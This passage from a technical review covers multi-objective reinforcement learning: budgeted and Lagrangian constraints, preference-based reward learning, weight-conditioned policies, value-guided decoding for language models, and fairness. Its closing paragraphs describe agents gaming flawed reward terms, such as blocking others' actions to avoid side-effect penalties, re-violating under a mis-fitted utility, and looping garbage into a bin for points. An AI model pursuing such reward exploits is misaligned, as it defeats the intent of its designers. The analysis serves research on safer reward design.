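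The experiments compared fixed penalties, weighted sums, a Lagrangian limit on average violations, and a utility with a budget for each episode. With the budgeted utility, the game score counts almost fully while the agent stays within its budget and hardly at all once the agent exceeds it. This method optimises expected scalarised return (ESR). The agent observes its accumulated rewards and learns from the change in utility at each step. All the agents used a policy-gradient method, which adjusts the policy directly.

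The methods achieved about the same trade-offs between average score and average violations, and avoiding nearly all killing cost each about 16% of its score. Their worst episodes differed:

| Method | Average score | Episodes with more than one killing | Average killings in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget of one per episode | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Lagrangian, average limit of 0.5 | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
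| Weighted sum, ethical weight of 0.1 | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The weighted-sum agent in the table killed almost twice as often on average as the others, so its bad episodes partly reflect a more lenient trade-off. The Lagrangian agent is a fairer comparison because its average was nearly the same as the budget agent's. The budget agent had slightly fewer bad episodes than the Lagrangian agent, as expected. The difference was much larger in a second task, about overharvesting wood, where the budget agent had more than one violation in 10% of episodes and the Lagrangian agent in 55%. The size of the advantage is uncertain because each setting had only three training runs, and one run in the wood task collapsed.

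### Learning the trade-off from comparisons

People often find it easier to say which of two behaviours they prefer than to write a reward. Mu, Luan and Jia (2025), in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, show a teacher two short clips along with a list of weights, and ask which clip is better under those weights. The learner fits a reward vector to the answers. If R and R′ are the clips' predicted return vectors, the probability that the teacher prefers the first is

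1 / (1 + exp(−w·(R − R′)))

Suppose the two clips have rewards of (3, 0) and (1, 4) for speed and safety. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the difference in weighted sums is 0.2, so the model gives the first clip a 55% chance of being preferred. With the weights reversed, the difference is −2.2 and the chance falls to 10%. Comparisons under different weights therefore let the learner separate the objectives. It then runs envelope Q-learning on the fitted rewards.

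Mu and colleagues prove that a perfect teacher's answers can identify every policy on a convex front, and that questions with all the weight on one objective can identify a non-convex front. The proofs establish slightly less than the paper claims, because a zero weight can select a dominated policy, such as (10, 0) when (10, 3) is available. The procedure for non-convex fronts also keeps (10, 0), because it discards a policy only if another is strictly better in every objective.

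In experiments, the method roughly matched envelope Q-learning trained on the true rewards in Deep Sea Treasure and Fruit Tree, and did better in simulated energy storage and highway driving. The better results are surprising because the teacher was a program that calculated its answers from the same true rewards, so it had no extra information. The fitted rewards may simply have been easier to learn from. Each round of questions used 300 pairs of clips under ten lists of weights, and giving those 3,000 answers would be demanding for a human teacher.

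In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) ask people to compare two behaviours, a simpler question that involves no weights. A person can answer that the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. Earlier methods usually discarded cases where people couldn't decide, but these cases show where objectives conflict.

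Let δ be the list of differences between the behaviours, with one entry per objective. The model gives each answer a score:

- First better: half the sum of the entries of δ
- Second better: minus half that sum
- Equal: a constant α
- Incomparable: γ times the spread of the entries, plus a constant β

Here γ is the person's sensitivity to conflict, not a discount factor, and the spread is the length of δ after subtracting its mean from every entry. The probability of each answer is proportional to the exponential of its score. With α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.5, a difference of (4, 4) gives "first better" a probability of 94%, and a difference of (6, −6) gives "incomparable" the same probability. A difference of (10, −1) gives "first better" a probability of 64%, even though the first option is worse in one objective, so in this model a large gain in one objective can still outweigh a small loss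 in another.

With two objectives, unlimited answers determine both reward components, except for which is which and how strongly they conflict. The strength is uncertain because the answers could be the same whether the conflict is large or the person readily says "incomparable". With three or more objectives, infinitely many reward vectors fit the answers equally well. For example, differences of (3, 0, 0) and (−1, 2, 2) have the same sum and spread, so the model predicts the same answers for both, even though the first makes no objective worse and the second worsens one to improve the other two.

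This limits what an agent can do with the learned rewards. If it maximises their equally weighted sum, it finds a policy that is also best for the equally weighted true rewards. With two objectives, policies that are best under other positive weights are also Pareto optimal, though the agent may find only part of the front. With three, the guarantee of Pareto optimality covers nearly equal weights, such as (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). At extreme weights, another policy might be better in every objective, by up to a quarter of the largest objective's range. With four or more objectives, only the guarantee for nearly equal weights remains.

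Fitting the model is also harder than with one objective. Drago and colleagues prove that no model with the behaviour they require has a convex loss, so training can stop at a poor local optimum. They give a workaround for two objectives. Asking about each objective separately, as some earlier methods do, avoids mixing up the components but requires people to answer more questions.

### Leaving the choice to the user

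A policy that takes weights as an input lets the user change the trade-off without retraining. Mu and colleagues suggest that the operator of an energy store could give more weight to cost when electricity is expensive, and more to battery life when the system is under stress. In a car, the user could give more weight to safety in bad weather.

Weights can be hard to use because behaviour may change abruptly or not at all when they are adjusted. In the Public Civility Game, a user who moves the ethical weight from 0.3 to 0.6 sees no difference, while moving it from 0.69 to 0.71 changes what happens to the garbage. Showing users the three policies and their consequences would be clearer than offering a slider for the weight. They could then choose whether to hit a neighbour, leave litter or arrive two steps later without knowing what a weight of 0.7 means.

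A full Pareto front becomes harder to show as the number of objectives grows. To plot their Fruit Tree results, Mu and colleagues added the first three nutrients together and the last three together, so a user can't tell from the plot which policies provide plenty of protein but no fat. Their experiments also used randomly sampled weights instead of weights chosen by a user. The results are evidence that the agent responds to weights, but not that people can choose weights that match what they want.

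Someone must also decide who should set the weights. A driver who lowers the weight on safety saves time, while pedestrians bear much of the added risk. A designer can protect them by fixing a minimum level of safety and letting the user adjust only the weights on the other objectives.

### Several rewards in language models

Developers want a language model's answers to be helpful, harmless and accurate, and these aims can conflict. Most multi-reward training of language models uses policy gradients, so the convergence theorems for Q-learning do not apply to it. *Rewarded soups* (2023) trains one copy of a model for each reward and then averages the copies' parameters in chosen proportions. *Conditioned language policy* (2024) trains one model that can follow different weightings of the rewards, and *Rewards-in-context* (2024) puts the desired reward levels into the prompt.

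Value functions are more directly involved in value-guided decoding, which leaves the original model unchanged and steers it as it writes. For each objective, a separate network learns to predict the final reward from an unfinished text, assuming that the original model writes the rest. If p is the original model's probability for the next token (a word or part of a word), the new probability is proportional to

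p × exp(w·Q / β)

where Q is the vector of predicted rewards and β controls how far the text may depart from the original model's style. Suppose two tokens are equally likely and have predicted rewards of (8, 2) and (3, 9) for helpfulness and harmlessness. With β = 1 and weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the weighted sums are 6.2 and 4.8, and the first token's probability rises to 80%. With equal weights, it falls to 27%. The user can change the weights in the middle of a sentence.

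Learning these predictions is policy evaluation, which is guaranteed to converge when the values are stored in a table, but not when they are approximated by the neural networks that real systems use. Even perfect predictions would not give the best text, because they are based on guidance stopping after the next token. If an opening can lead to an answer worth 10, but the original model reaches that answer only 5% of the time and otherwise gets 0, the prediction is 0.5. The system would prefer an opening that always leads to a dull answer worth 3.

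There is an exact alternative if the aim is to maximise the weighted reward minus β times the divergence from the original model. The correct value of an unfinished text is then

β log E[ exp(w·r / β) ]

where r is the final reward vector and the average is over the original model's continuations. At β = 1, this values the difficult opening at about 7.0, so the system would choose it over the dull one. But the weights are now inside the exponential, so combining separately trained values no longer works. Suppose the continuations are worth (10, 0) or (0, 10) with equal probability. With equal weights, the correct value is 5, but computing a value for each reward alone and averaging the two gives about 9.3. A developer must either train again for each weighting, train a network that takes the weights as input, or accept the error.

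### Fairness, units and flawed measures

Pareto optimality does not imply fairness. If the dam's two objectives are the welfare of farmers and of people on the shore, policy A (10, 0) is Pareto optimal although the people on the shore get nothing. The usual reply is that the Pareto front only removes wasteful options, and someone must then apply a standard of fairness, such as Nash welfare or the position of the worst-off group. Smith and colleagues suggest that their transformation can serve this purpose when each objective represents one person's preferences. But the reward vector then needs a separate component for each person or group. If the designer records only total welfare, no utility function chosen later can recover how the policy divides it.

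Another objection is that weights hide value judgements in the choice of units. Halving the reward for using the bin would double the required ethical weight to 1.4, so neither the reward nor the weight has a moral meaning on its own. Units matter even more with the transformation of Smith and colleagues, where a loss of 2 contributes −6.4 to the score but the same loss recorded as 4 half-units contributes −53.6.

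*Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends vector rewards because they keep ethical trade-offs explicit. *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem* (Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues, 2018) adds that ethical, legal and safety frameworks all require decisions about conflicting factors, so using a single reward doesn't avoid those decisions. An inspector who sees values of (4.67, −10, 0) can tell that a policy harms the neighbour, which the weighted total alone would not reveal. But to judge the trade-off, the inspector also needs to know what one unit of each reward represents.

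Some values may have no common measure. Smith and colleagues accept that there is no exact conversion rate between moral values, but their function still implies one. For small changes, one unit of the second objective is worth one unit of the first at (4, 4) and five units at (9, 1). A strict priority avoids a finite rate, but only because no amount of the lower value can make up for any loss of the higher one. Drago and colleagues let people answer "incomparable", which records the difficulty more accurately, but the agent must still choose an action that favours one value over the other.

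An objective kept as a separate component can also be badly specified. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, show that a penalty for side effects can reward an agent for preventing any irreversible change, including changes that other agents make. For example, a robot that loses reward whenever its surroundings differ from their starting state could gain by stopping someone from eating lunch. They trace such incentives to the choice of baseline state and the choice of how to measure distance from it. Their own penalty measures how many states the agent has made harder to reach than if it had done nothing. *Be Considerate* instead makes the agent consider how its actions affect the wellbeing and agency of others, since a side effect that everyone likes needs no penalty.

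Learned components can fail in less obvious ways. Singh and colleagues trained one utility function on comparisons of episodes from earlier agents, made according to a fixed ethical rule. In a task about disproportionate force, none of those episodes contained more than one violation. At high game scores, the fitted function assigned a utility of −26.2 to an episode with one violation and −21.9 to an episode with three, so an agent that had already broken the rule could increase its utility by breaking it again.

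Smith and colleagues argue that using several objectives reduces the danger of relying on a flawed measure, provided that the measures are not closely correlated and none can dominate. The agent then has less to gain from exploiting any one of them. Ethical embedding instead deliberately makes the ethical components dominate. If an agent could pull the garbage out of the bin and push it back in for another 10 points, the policy with the highest evaluative value might do so forever, and a larger ethical weight would only strengthen the incentive. A potential-based reward would remove this loophole, since the agent would lose as many points for taking the garbage out as it gained for putting it back.
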